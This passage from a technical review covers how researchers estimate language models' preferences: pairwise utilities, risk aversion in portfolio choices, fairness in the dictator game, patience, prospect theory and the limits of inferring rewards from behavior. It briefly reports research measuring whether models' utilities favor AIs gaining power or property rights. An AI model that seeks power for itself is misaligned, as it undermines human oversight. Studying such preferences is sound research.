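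Of 10,000 random triples, 99.78% were transitive (contained no cycle), compared with about 75% for random answers. The fitted utilities matched the answers on 92.79% of the pairs. The same pairs were used to fit the utilities, so this figure measures how well one scale summarizes the answers, whereas Zhou and Ackerman's 94.4% measures how well held-out answers were predicted. The highest utility was 6.62, for automatically adapting material for students with impaired vision, and the lowest was −9.65, for presenting Western culture as superior.

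Autenrieth found that GPT-5.1 mostly agreed with the experts where they agreed with each other, and took clear positions where they didn't. On emotional support, the main example, 5.9% of the experts wanted an AI to provide it directly, 47.1% wanted the AI to notice stress and refer the student to a person, and 47.1% thought both had their place. Scenarios about emotional and aesthetic matters had the highest win rate of any topic, at 60%, which Autenrieth interprets to mean that these matters were the model's top priority.

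The win rate doesn't really support that reading. Each topic contains as many scenarios that contradict its principles as scenarios that follow them, so a strong commitment to a topic raises some win rates and lowers others. A topic can reach 60% just because the scenarios that contradict its principles are mild. The emotional topic has only 12 scenarios, and none is among the five lowest-ranked. The difference in utility between following a principle and contradicting it would better measure how strongly GPT-5.1 favors that principle. The study covers one model and one language, and Autenrieth plans to extend it to others.

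### Compared with models that name the values

Estimating utilities from pairwise comparisons can reveal preferences that nobody thought to include in a formula. It also puts very different outcomes on one scale without first scoring each one on every value. The method still depends on which outcomes people write, and it will miss any preference that none of them involves.

The main disadvantage of utilities is that they don't explain why a model prefers one outcome to another. If a model prefers that AIs gain the right to own property, the utility doesn't show whether this reflects fairness, self-interest or a guess about what the questioner wants to hear. In the mushroom task, a researcher can change how helpful a statement is while keeping it true, and see how the model's choice changes. The weight estimated from these choices also predicts choices among new statements, whereas a new outcome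 has no utility until the model has compared it with others or a probe has estimated one.

Some studies compare named values without estimating utilities. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) sorts the considerations in everyday dilemmas from Reddit under four values, including security and stability, and benevolence and connection. For each pair of values, it reports how often a model favors one over the other in dilemmas where both occur. These percentages are easy to read, but they don't adjust for how much of each value was at stake. A model that usually favors benevolence may have been given dilemmas in which benevolence mattered a great deal and security very little.

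Researchers can also fit the utilities first and then decide which values to look for in them. Mazeika and colleagues scored their outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and correlated the scores with the fitted utilities. In larger models, the utilities were more negatively correlated with coercive power (power that relies on physical force), while their moderate correlation with other kinds of power didn't change with scale. These correlations can be misleading if the outcomes that give an AI power also tend to be useful or prestigious. Researchers could score the outcomes on those features too and fit all the weights together. The model would then be a weighted sum like the one for honesty and kindness, except that researchers would choose the values after seeing which outcomes the language model prefers.

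## Estimating attitudes to risk, time and fairness

Pairwise utilities can't predict a choice about an outcome that nobody has compared or probed. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming a formula for utility. For example, if utility depends only on an investment's return and risk, a single number describes how an agent trades one against the other, and that number predicts the agent's choice between any two investments. But the number means little if the formula is wrong.

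Buchanan and Foster fitted a formula of this kind to twelve language models' choices between investment portfolios, and tested whether those choices were consistent enough for the formula to make sense.

### From token scores to utilities

A language model gives every token a score $u_i$, and the software samples one by the softmax rule at temperature $\tau$. Buchanan and Foster prove that this gives the same probabilities as adding a random Gumbel draw $\varepsilon_i$, multiplied by the temperature, to every score and taking the highest total:

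$$U_i = u_i + \tau \varepsilon_i$$

With two tokens the proof is short. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws is below $x$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Token A has the higher total when $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$ is below $(u_A - u_B)/\tau$, so

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)/\tau}}$$

This is McFadden's conditional logit model. McFadden had to assume that the factors an analyst can't observe follow a Gumbel distribution. In a language model, the sampling software guarantees the conditional logit probabilities, so the equivalence is exact.

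But it holds for every token a model generates, including the next word of a cake recipe, so it doesn't turn scores into preferences. That takes a further assumption:

$$u_i = \kappa V_i + \zeta$$

$V_i$ is the utility of the portfolio labeled $i$. The scale $\kappa$ converts utility into score units and must be the same in every prompt. The term $\zeta$ shifts all the scores in a prompt equally, so it cancels when we compare two options. For $V_i$ to be a stable preference, it must also depend only on what the portfolio offers, and not on its label, its position or the other options.

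Choice probabilities depend only on the precision, $\kappa/\tau$. The researcher sets the temperature, $\tau$, and $\kappa$ is a property of the model. If a company doesn't disclose the temperature, researchers can't separate $\kappa$ from $\tau$, but they can still estimate the model's attitude to risk.

### Choosing between two portfolios

Each prompt describes two annual portfolios by their expected return $\mu$, from 2% to 18%, and their standard deviation $\sigma$, from 10% to 55%, which measures how widely the return varies. The model must answer "A" or "B". Buchanan and Foster assume the utility

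$$V = \mu - \rho(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\rho$ is risk aversion (the paper calls it $\beta$) and $\sigma^2+\mu^2$ is the average squared return. An agent with $\rho = 0$ looks only at the expected return, and one with a negative $\rho$ seeks risk.

Suppose the safe portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the risky one returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. Their average squared returns are $100+25=125$ and $1225+144=1369$, so the risky portfolio has the higher utility if $7 > 1244\rho$, or $\rho < 0.0056$. For Gemma 2, the fitted $\rho$ is 0.0079, which gives utilities of 4.0 for the safe portfolio and 1.2 for the risky one. Multiplying the difference, risky minus safe, of −2.8 by a $\kappa$ of 0.25 gives log odds of −0.70, so the fit predicts that Gemma 2 picks the risky portfolio 33% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for five of the open models.

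| Model | Risk aversion $\rho$ | Scale $\kappa$ | Utility gap, risky minus safe | Picks the risky portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.63 | 2.9 | 86% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 1.48 | 1.4 | 90% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.25 | −2.8 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.04 | −4.3 | 46% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.10 | −7.1 | 33% |

Gemma 4 is more risk averse than Qwen 3 but picks the risky portfolio more often, because its choices are more precise, meaning that they follow its utilities more closely. Gemma 2 and Ministral pick the risky portfolio equally often, even though Ministral is much more risk averse. Choices from a single menu therefore can't separate risk aversion from precision, as with honesty and precision in the cake example.

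### Reading scores and counting answers

For open models, Buchanan and Foster read the scores of the two labels directly, which takes one run of the model per menu. They show each menu in both orders and take half the difference between the two score gaps, which removes any constant advantage of the first position. They then regress this corrected gap on the differences in $\mu$ and in $\sigma^2+\mu^2$. The slope on the return is $\kappa$ and the slope on the squared return is $-\kappa\rho$, so $\rho$ is minus the second slope divided by the first.

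For the closed models, they count answers sampled at temperature 1. They present each of 400 menus in both orders and ask about each version 20 times, which gives 16,000 answers per model. They then use maximum likelihood to find the slopes that make the observed answers most probable, and calculate $\rho$ by the same division.

An algorithm selected menus in which return and risk differed widely and varied independently, so that the fit could separate the two slopes. When the researchers drew menus at random instead, the open models' risk aversion hardly changed, but the formula explained only 48–71% of the variation in the score gaps, down from 89–98%. The high figures therefore depend heavily on menus with large differences, and the formula predicts ordinary comparisons less well.

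### Twelve risk-averse models

All twelve models were risk averse. Among the closed models, $\rho$ was 0.007 for GPT-4o, 0.005 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.004 for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The next table gives the estimates for the seven open models. Its last two columns show estimates from a compact version of the prompt and a version with neutral synonyms, such as "select" for "choose".

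| Model | Main prompt | Compact prompt | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

With the main prompt, the range is large in practical terms. Qwen 3 (8B) would choose a portfolio with a standard deviation of 35% over the safe portfolio above only if its expected return were at least about 8.6%. For Ministral, the required return is about 24%, which is more than any portfolio in the experiment offered.

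Results from the other prompts undermine much of this comparison. Ministral's risk aversion falls by more than half when the wording changes. The small Llama model is almost indifferent to risk with the compact prompt, but it is the most risk-averse open model with the neutral synonyms. Every estimate in the table is positive, so it seems well supported that models tend to avoid risk in this task, but their ranking is much less reliable.

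*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found partly similar results with a different game, in which a player earns more by opening more boxes but loses everything if one of them hides a bomb. GPT and Llama were more risk averse than people, while DeepSeek and Qwen were less so and mostly opened 50 of the 100 boxes. Opening 50 maximizes expected earnings, so these two models' choices may reflect calculation rather than a taste for risk.

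### Six tests of consistency

Economists often check that choices are consistent before fitting a utility function to them. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of this check to language models. A GPT model divided budgets in decisions about risk, time, social preferences and consumption. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that language models can be highly consistent, sometimes more so than people. Reusens and colleagues add that such results are very sensitive to the prompt.

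Buchanan and Foster use six tests, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Test | Menu | Requirement | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two portfolios | All probability falls on the permitted labels | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | The same portfolio under both labels | Both labels are equally likely | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | The better one is more likely | 1.00 for all |
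| Transitivity | Three portfolios, compared in pairs | If x beats y and y beats z, x beats z | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | A series of portfolios running from worse to better than a reference | The preference switches somewhere along the series | 1.00 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Two portfolios, with and without a third that is worse than both | The odds between the first two stay the same | 0.12 to 0.92 |

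Some of the high scores are easier to reach than they look. The transitivity test counts only cases in which the first two answers form a chain, so random answers would pass half the time. The lowest score, 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, is well above that, but it means about 14% of the counted cases were cycles. The continuity test requires at least one switch, so a model that switched back and forth would also pass.

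Reflexivity and independence fail most because they require exact choice probabilities. Monotonicity, transitivity and continuity depend only on which option is more likely to be chosen, so a small bias doesn't matter unless it reverses the answer. Two identical portfolios have equal utility, so any bias toward the first or second position decides the choice.

Gemma 2 adds about 0.72 to the log odds of whichever option comes first. On the worked menu, it would then pick the risky portfolio about 50% of the time when that portfolio comes first and 20% when it comes second. Gemma 4 has a bias of 0.57 toward the second option, which moves its rate from 83% when the risky portfolio comes first to 94% when it comes second, so it prefers that portfolio in either order.

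Data in Buchanan and Foster's appendix show that open models sometimes chose a portfolio by its position in the list even when the two portfolios differed. This contradicts their claim that position bias appears only when the portfolios are identical and so has no economic consequence. The models never chose the same position in both orders when one portfolio was clearly better, but they did so in 14% of menus that traded return against risk and in 42% of menus whose two portfolios had equal utility under the formula. The bias matters little to an investor in the equal-utility menus, because the options are about equally good. In the menus that traded return against risk, it means that whoever writes the list can influence which portfolio a client gets.

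The independence failures have a similar explanation. Within one prompt, the softmax rule makes the odds between two options independent of the other options. But adding a third portfolio changes the prompt, and the model recomputes every option's score from the whole text. Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position causes both the reflexivity and independence failures, and they report that scores on the two tests are strongly correlated. However, the correlation across their twelve models is only about 0.24. For example, Gemma 2 scores high on reflexivity (0.80) and low on independence (0.33), while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite does the reverse (0.00 and 0.80).

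The independence score also penalizes models with precise choices. For one comparison it equals $2/(1+e^{|D|})$, where $D$ is the change in the log odds. Gemma 4 has the lowest score, 0.12, which corresponds to a change of about 2.7. The small Llama model's score of 0.92 corresponds to a change of only 0.16. Dividing each change by the model's $\kappa$ converts it to percentage points of expected return. The order then reverses, with the third portfolio shifting Gemma 4's comparison by about 1.8 points and Llama's by about 4.2. These conversions are rough because the published scores are averages, but they suggest that a low score can come more from high precision than from an unstable preference.

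### Training a model to have a chosen attitude to risk

Someone who delegates investments to a language model may want it to have a different attitude to risk from its default. Buchanan and Foster trained the small Llama model toward two targets, a nearly risk-neutral $\rho$ of 0.0001 and a more cautious one of 0.0045. For each training menu, they calculated the score gap implied by the target utility, $\kappa(V_A - V_B)$, and adjusted the model to bring its own gap closer to this one. The training objective also penalized position bias, probability outside the permitted labels, and changes caused by a third portfolio.

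On new menus, the fitted values were 0.000087 and 0.004560. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their reported standard errors, the targets are about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors from the fitted values. The differences are still negligible in practice. For the cautious model, the difference changes the comparison in the worked menu by less than a tenth of a percentage point of return.

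The experiment also checks the estimator, because the researchers knew roughly what it should return. It is weaker evidence that the trained preference is stable. An earlier version of the training, without most of the extra terms, also hit both targets, but its nearly risk-neutral model scored only 0.61 on reflexivity and 0.36 on independence, compared with 0.99 and 0.95 under the full version. A model can therefore have the correct $\rho$ on two-portfolio menus and still change its choices when the menu grows. The new menus also had the same format as the training menus, so it remains unclear whether the trained caution would carry over to insurance or a job offer.

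Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) took a similar approach to strategic games in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They found that untrained agents cooperated too much and responded too little to incentives. They trained agents on the best strategies under two explicit utility functions.

### Fairness in the dictator game

Cook and colleagues estimate how much language models dislike unequal payoffs. In their dictator game, the model offers another player a share $p$ of a pot of money and keeps the rest. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything, so a selfish player offers nothing. As a check, they also ran a game in which the other player chooses which share to take. In that game, an even split is both fair and selfishly optimal, and nearly all the offers were close to one half.

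They use the utility that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999:

$$v(p) = (1-p) - a\,\max(1-2p,\,0) - b\,\max(2p-1,\,0)$$

The parameter $a$ measures dislike of keeping more than the other player gets, and $b$ measures dislike of keeping less. (Cook and colleagues call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the reverse of the usual letters.) When a player offers less than half, giving away one more point reduces their own payoff by one and the gap by two, so giving more is worthwhile if $a$ is above 0.5. Unless $a$ is exactly 0.5, the best offer is therefore either nothing or half, and an offer of 30% fits the formula only as noise.

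$a$ was between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models with estimates, and 0.17 for the ninth, Llama 4 Maverick. It was about 0.42 in a summary of experiments on people. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, so the researchers couldn't estimate its parameters. They conclude that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do.

The size of these estimates isn't reliable, because the formula has one parameter too many for this game. Cook and colleagues turn utilities into probabilities with the softmax rule and a noise scale $s$, the inverse of the precision. The log probability of an offer then rises with slope $(2a-1)/s$ until the offer reaches one half, and falls with slope $(1+2b)/s$ beyond that. The two slopes can be estimated from the offers, but $a$, $b$ and $s$ can't be separately estimated from two slopes. The first row below is the published estimate for Mistral v0.3, and the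 other two rows give different parameter values that predict exactly the same offers.

| $a$ | $b$ | Noise $s$ | Offers of 40% per even split | Offers of 60% per even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 2.84 | 3.34 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Part of the conclusion still holds. If offers become more common as they approach an even split, $a$ must be above 0.5 and so above the human average. The data don't determine whether $b$ is above or below the human benchmark of 0.49. Researchers could find out by varying the cost of giving, for example by doubling whatever the other player receives. They could also remove the extra parameter by using one coefficient for both kinds of inequality, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does in repeated games.

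The offers also depended heavily on the role in the prompt. As an adviser to the player, Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving away about 1% of the pot. It offered about 16% when the prompt addressed it directly as the player, and 44% when the prompt described the game in the third person and asked it to take the player's role. An adviser may have good reason to put a client's money first, so its low offer needn't mean a different attitude to fairness. The gap between the other two versions is harder to justify. The models also became more selfish when Cook and colleagues presented the same decision as a currency exchange.

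Some of the apparent fairness may come from imperfectly recalled research. When asked to explain an offer of 40%, Phi 4 said that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%. Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in the dictator game a refusal costs the dictator nothing. The explanation therefore suggests that Phi 4 was reasoning about the wrong game. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) did use the ultimatum game and found only moderate concern for fairness in Gemma-7B and Qwen.

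### Patience in a job search

Cook and colleagues estimate patience from decisions to accept or reject job offers. Their setting extends the McCall model of job search, in which a worker can take the current wage or wait for a better one. The discount factor $\delta$ measures how much income in the next period counts relative to income now.

In a simple version, wages are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a job lasts forever, and waiting pays nothing. A worker who calculates correctly accepts any wage above a threshold $w$, measured as a fraction of the top wage, that satisfies

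$$w = \frac{\delta(1+w^2)}{2}$$

A worker who accepts 63 but rejects anything lower has a $\delta$ of about 0.90. A threshold of 87 implies 0.99, and a threshold of 27 implies 0.50.

This inference assumes that the agent solves the problem correctly. A patient agent that underestimated its chance of a better offer would accept too early and appear impatient. Cook and colleagues found that the job-search choices fitted a consistent utility less well than the dictator offers did, and that the preferences were more fragile. Reusens and colleagues cite work in which language models discounted the future more steeply than people did, and similar errors might explain that result.

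Fitting a parameter to a model that doesn't understand the task measures confusion as if it were a preference, so one safeguard is to test the model's understanding first. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, fitted fairness, patience and risk parameters only to models that had passed a competence test for the relevant game. Of their nine models, which are now old, six passed for the ultimatum game, three for the game about waiting and two for the game about gambling.

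### Prospect theory or expected utility

The portfolio formula treats risk in the same way whether an investment gains or loses money. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, gives losses extra weight. An amount $x$ has the value

$$v(x) = x^{\alpha} \ \text{ for gains}, \qquad v(x) = -\lambda |x|^{\alpha} \ \text{ for losses}$$

where $\alpha$ describes how quickly sensitivity to larger amounts fades, and $\lambda$ is loss aversion. (Neither symbol has its earlier meaning here.) In the standard human estimate $\lambda$ is 2.25, and a recent meta-analysis puts it at 1.96.

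Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, compared five ways of valuing options. Nine language models chose between a sure amount and a gamble with equal chances of two outcomes, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. The candidates were:

- expected value, which adds no curve at all
- expected utility, with the same curve $\alpha$ for gains and losses
- prospect theory, which adds $\lambda$
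- full prospect theory, with separate curves for gains and losses
- a model built from the language model's own ratings of how each outcome would feel

They ranked the candidates by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is twice the negative log-likelihood plus $k\ln n$, where $k$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of choices. A lower score is better. With about 2,700 choices per language model, each extra parameter adds 7.9 to the score, so it improves the score only if it makes the data at least roughly 50 times more probable.

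One of the two versions of prospect theory fit best for eight of the nine language models. Yet the estimates of $\lambda$ ranged only from 0.88 to 1.59, so the models showed little of the loss aversion for which prospect theory is known. An even bet to win or lose £10 shows how prospect theory can still fit best. Expected value and the symmetric expected-utility formula both give this bet a value of zero, so they predict that a model accepts it half the time. With $\alpha = 1$, a precision of 2 and a $\lambda$ of only 1.1, prospect theory predicts 27%. Most of the language models accepted between 11% and 38% of the gambles whose expected value equaled the sure amount, so even a slight extra weight on losses can improve the fit a great deal.

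The BIC comparison therefore identifies which of five formulas best summarizes these choices, given its number of parameters. It doesn't establish that losses count for much more than gains, or that the top-ranked formula fits well. None of the five fitted Llama 4 Maverick's choices well.

Only gambles that mix a gain with a loss can measure loss aversion. The loss-aversion parameter $\lambda$ doesn't enter choices between gains, and in choices between losses it multiplies both options, so it can't be separated from the precision. Marks and Vollberg also don't interpret $\lambda$ when the fit predicts at least 98% of choices, because nearly deterministic answers barely constrain it. This rule excluded all but one of the conditions in a second study, about stock trading.

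The ratings of feelings gave very different results. When the models rated one outcome at a time, they mostly rated gains more intensely than equal losses, and small amounts almost as intensely as large ones. When two of the models rated all the outcomes together, their ratings became nearly proportional to the amounts. The formula built from the ratings didn't reliably predict choices better than the amounts of money did, so asking a language model how a loss would feel is a poor substitute for observing its choices.

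### Risk attitudes after reasoning

Buchanan and Foster describe their estimates as a model's default preference before it reasons. In a robustness check, they had four small open models explain their reasoning before choosing. The table gives risk aversion and position bias in each condition. Dividing each published bias by $\kappa$ converts it to the expected return, in percentage points, that would offset it.

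| Model | $\rho$, direct | $\rho$, reasoning | Position bias, direct | Position bias, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 1.0 | 1.9, toward the second option |

All four models stayed risk averse, but two became much less so, and Gemma 2 moved from third place to first. A single-token estimate therefore seems to predict whether these models will be risk averse or risk seeking after reasoning, but not how strongly. Reasoning also increased the position bias in every case, even relative to the larger $\kappa$.

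Three of the four models weren't trained to reason at length. The fourth, Qwen 3 (8B), has a reasoning mode, but Buchanan and Foster describe all the models they tested as non-thinking. The models in Marks and Vollberg's experiment weren't restricted to one token, and some were reasoning models. Five of the nine, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% when it had the lower. These five were close to risk neutral, with some preference for the sure amount when the expected values were equal. The stakes were small and the stated odds made expected values easy to calculate, so these models might still be cautious with a retirement portfolio. Giving one current model the same portfolio menus with its reasoning on and off would test the effect of reasoning more directly.

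## Separating what a model prefers from how it errs

Unlike a portfolio's payoff, the payoff in a game also depends on another player's choices, which creates more ways to mistake an error for a preference. Suppose two players each receive 10 tokens per round and can put any number of them into a common fund. Each token contributed returns 0.6 tokens to the giver and pays 0.9 to the other player, so the giver loses 0.4 tokens but the two players together gain 0.5. A language model that contributes only one token appears to put little weight on the other player's payoff.

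Now suppose there are two rounds, and in the second the partner copies whatever the model gave in the first. Giving a token in round one loses the model 0.4 but brings back 0.9 in round two, so even a selfish player should give all ten. Selfishness alone can't explain a low contribution. The model may have considered only the current round, or discounted the future so much that it valued a token in round two at less than 0.44 of a token in round one. Or it may have wrongly expected the partner to keep everything. If we assume perfect planning and correct beliefs when fitting the model's choices, we have to attribute all of these errors to preferences or noise.

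### Why behavior alone doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem has no general solution. They split an agent into a reward function $R$, which describes what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward into behavior and contains all the agent's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$, which specifies what the agent does in each situation. The theorem holds even if the observer knows this policy perfectly, so collecting more choices can't help.

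For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. An observer who can assume any planner, however odd, can therefore attribute any reward to the agent.

Preferring simple explanations is not enough to rule out odd planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its reward and planner, and show that three useless explanations are about as simple as any can be.

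| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and produces the observed behavior |
| 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Any explanation has to reproduce the behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior. The three explanations in the table add only a line or two to that shortest program. A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it must also specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers can change what they will pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to state by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that a sensible explanation is longer as a conjecture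 with qualitative support. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward from its opposite, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner leaves behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. Under the softmax choice rule, for example, choices depend only on the product of precision and utility. An agent with a precision of 2 and utilities of 0.75 for honesty and 0.25 for kindness therefore makes the same choices as one with a precision of −2 and utilities of −0.75 and −0.25. Choice models normally exclude the second agent by requiring precision to be positive, which is a reasonable assumption but can't be inferred from the choices.

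Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is being irrational. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that errors are random noise around the best choice. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this too strong, because real errors are systematic, but they consider a preference for simplicity too weak and hope for an assumption between the two.

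Looking inside the agent can also help. In their example, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and rely on the card odds, which favor her. Or she may want Bob to win so that he will like her, and rely on his confident manner, which suggests that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These opposite rewards lead to the same call through different algorithms, so someone who could read Alice's algorithm might be able to tell which reward she is pursuing. They would also need to know what the algorithm's variables refer to, since a variable labeled "probability of winning" may not represent that probability. Researchers who inspect the activations of open language models face the same difficulty.

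### A model with five kinds of imperfection

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, by Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, takes the middle course. Its Preference-Behavior Model assumes a utility with a few named goals and allows a few named imperfections, and estimates both together. Let $X$ be the model's own total payoff, $Y$ the partner's and $E$ an environmental outcome. The utility $U$ depends on a weighted average $M$ of the two payoffs, on the gap between them and on the environment:

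$$M = X + \theta_a\,(Y - X), \qquad U = \frac{\theta_m M + \theta_{env} E - \theta_{eq}\,|X-Y|}{10}$$

The material weight $\theta_m$ sets how much money counts, and the altruism parameter $\theta_a$ sets what share of that weight goes to the partner's money. A selfish agent has $\theta_a = 0$ and an even-handed one has $\theta_a = 0.5$. A positive $\theta_{eq}$ means the agent dislikes a payoff gap, as in the dictator game, and a negative one means it seeks a gap. The magnitudes of $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ add up to one, so their overall scale can't be confused with the precision.

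One environmental unit is worth $\theta_{env}/\theta_m$ tokens. This exchange rate between money and the environment rises steeply as the environmental weight approaches one. If the inequality weight is zero, a unit is worth one token at an environmental weight of 0.5, four at 0.8, and 49 at 0.98.

The behavioral parameters describe how choices depart from the best available action.

| Parameter | What it describes | Value without imperfection |
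|---|---|---|
| Precision $\beta$ | How closely choices follow the modelled values | Infinite |
| Discount factor $\delta$ | How much later rounds count | 1 |
| One-step planning $\omega$ | How often the agent ignores later rounds altogether | 0 |
| Repetition bias $b$ | A bonus for repeating the previous action, or a penalty if negative | 0 |
| Lapse rate $\epsilon$ | How often the agent picks at random | 0 |

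For each action $a$ in a situation $s$, the full planner calculates the immediate change in utility plus the discounted value of what follows, assuming the best choices from then on. Let $Q_{\text{full}}$ be this value and $Q_{\text{one}}$ the immediate change alone. Each way of planning has its own choice probabilities,

$$p_r(a \mid s) \propto \exp\{\beta Q_r(s,a) + bR_a\}$$

where $r$ is "full" or "one", and $R_a$ is 1 if $a$ repeats the previous action and 0 otherwise. The combined rule mixes the two and adds the lapses:

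$$P(a \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a \mid s) + \omega\, p_{\text{one}}(a \mid s)\big] + \frac{\epsilon}{\text{number of actions}}$$

Some of these parameters can have similar effects on the average choice but produce different distributions of choices when the same decision is repeated. In round one of the example, a contributed token is worth only 0.05 to a selfish player with a precision of 20 and a discount factor of 0.5. All contributions are therefore nearly equally good, and the player gives between three and seven tokens 44% of the time. A player who ignores the future in half of all decisions has a similar average contribution (5.1 tokens, compared with 6.0 for the first player), but usually gives almost everything or almost nothing, and gives between three and seven tokens only 7% of the time.

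Lapses and low precision also produce different errors. Softmax errors are mostly small, so in the last round the selfish player gives away all ten tokens about once in 5,400 decisions. A lapse rate of 10% raises this to about once in 108.

### One decision that hides the difference and one that reveals it

The table gives the average contributions of five agents in the two-round example. All five have a precision of 20, put no weight on inequality or the environment, and have no other imperfections. The partner's opening contribution doesn't affect the result, because each token is worth the same whatever the partner gives.

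| Agent | $\theta_a$ | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, plans ahead | 0 | 9.4 | 0.8 |
| Even-handed, plans ahead | 0.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Mostly for the partner, ignores later rounds | 0.69 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Selfish, ignores later rounds | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Selfish, plans ahead, wrongly expects the partner to keep everything | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In round one, the selfish planner and the short-sighted altruist give the same amount for unrelated reasons. For the planner, contributing a token loses 0.4 now and returns 0.9 later, a net gain of 0.5. The altruist considers only the current round and values contributing a token at $-0.4 \times 0.31 + 0.9 \times 0.69$, which is also about 0.5. The two have practically the same probability of making each contribution from 0 to 10, so repeating round one a thousand times wouldn't separate them.

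For agents that plan ahead, round one carries no information about altruism. Over both rounds, a contributed token raises each player's total by 0.5, so contributing is equally attractive however the agent divides its concern between the players.

Round two separates the three generous agents because it is the last round. Giving a token now takes 0.4 from the giver and adds 0.9 for the partner, so it is worthwhile only if $\theta_a$ is above $0.4/1.3$, or about 0.31. The selfish planner stops giving, and the other two continue.

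Neither round distinguishes the agent that plans badly from the one that has a false belief. Abels and colleagues deal with false beliefs by telling the language model exactly what rule its partner follows and using the same rule in their calculations. This works only if the language model takes the rule into account.

### Priors as assumptions about rationality

The fit starts from priors, which define how plausible each parameter value is before any choices are observed. The priors on the preferences are deliberately even. Every $\theta_a$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, as is every division of the other weights, and inequality seeking is as plausible as inequality aversion.

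The behavioral priors favor good decisions. The discount factor has a prior mean of 0.8, one-step planning and lapses each have a prior mean of 0.2, and the repetition bias is centered on zero. The prior also favors high precision, making values below 10 fairly implausible. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Given only round-one choices from the example, the fit would favor the planners over the short-sighted altruist, even though those choices don't distinguish between them.

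The procedure then estimates all the parameters jointly, using the same Bayesian approach as for the politeness model. If a low contribution could come from selfishness or poor planning, combinations of both remain plausible, and the interval for $\theta_a$ widens to include them. Fixing the discount factor in advance would narrow the interval but hide this uncertainty.

### Three games and fifteen elicitation tasks

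Abels and colleagues tested three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, in three games against a scripted partner. Each game lasted one to five rounds, with choices from 0 to 10.

- The public goods game works like the example, except that contributions also help or harm the environment.
- In the collective-risk game, both players risk losing part of the tokens they keep, and the environment suffers, if their joint contribution falls short of a threshold.
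- In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared resource that regrows but can collapse, and each unit of effort earns less when the total is high.

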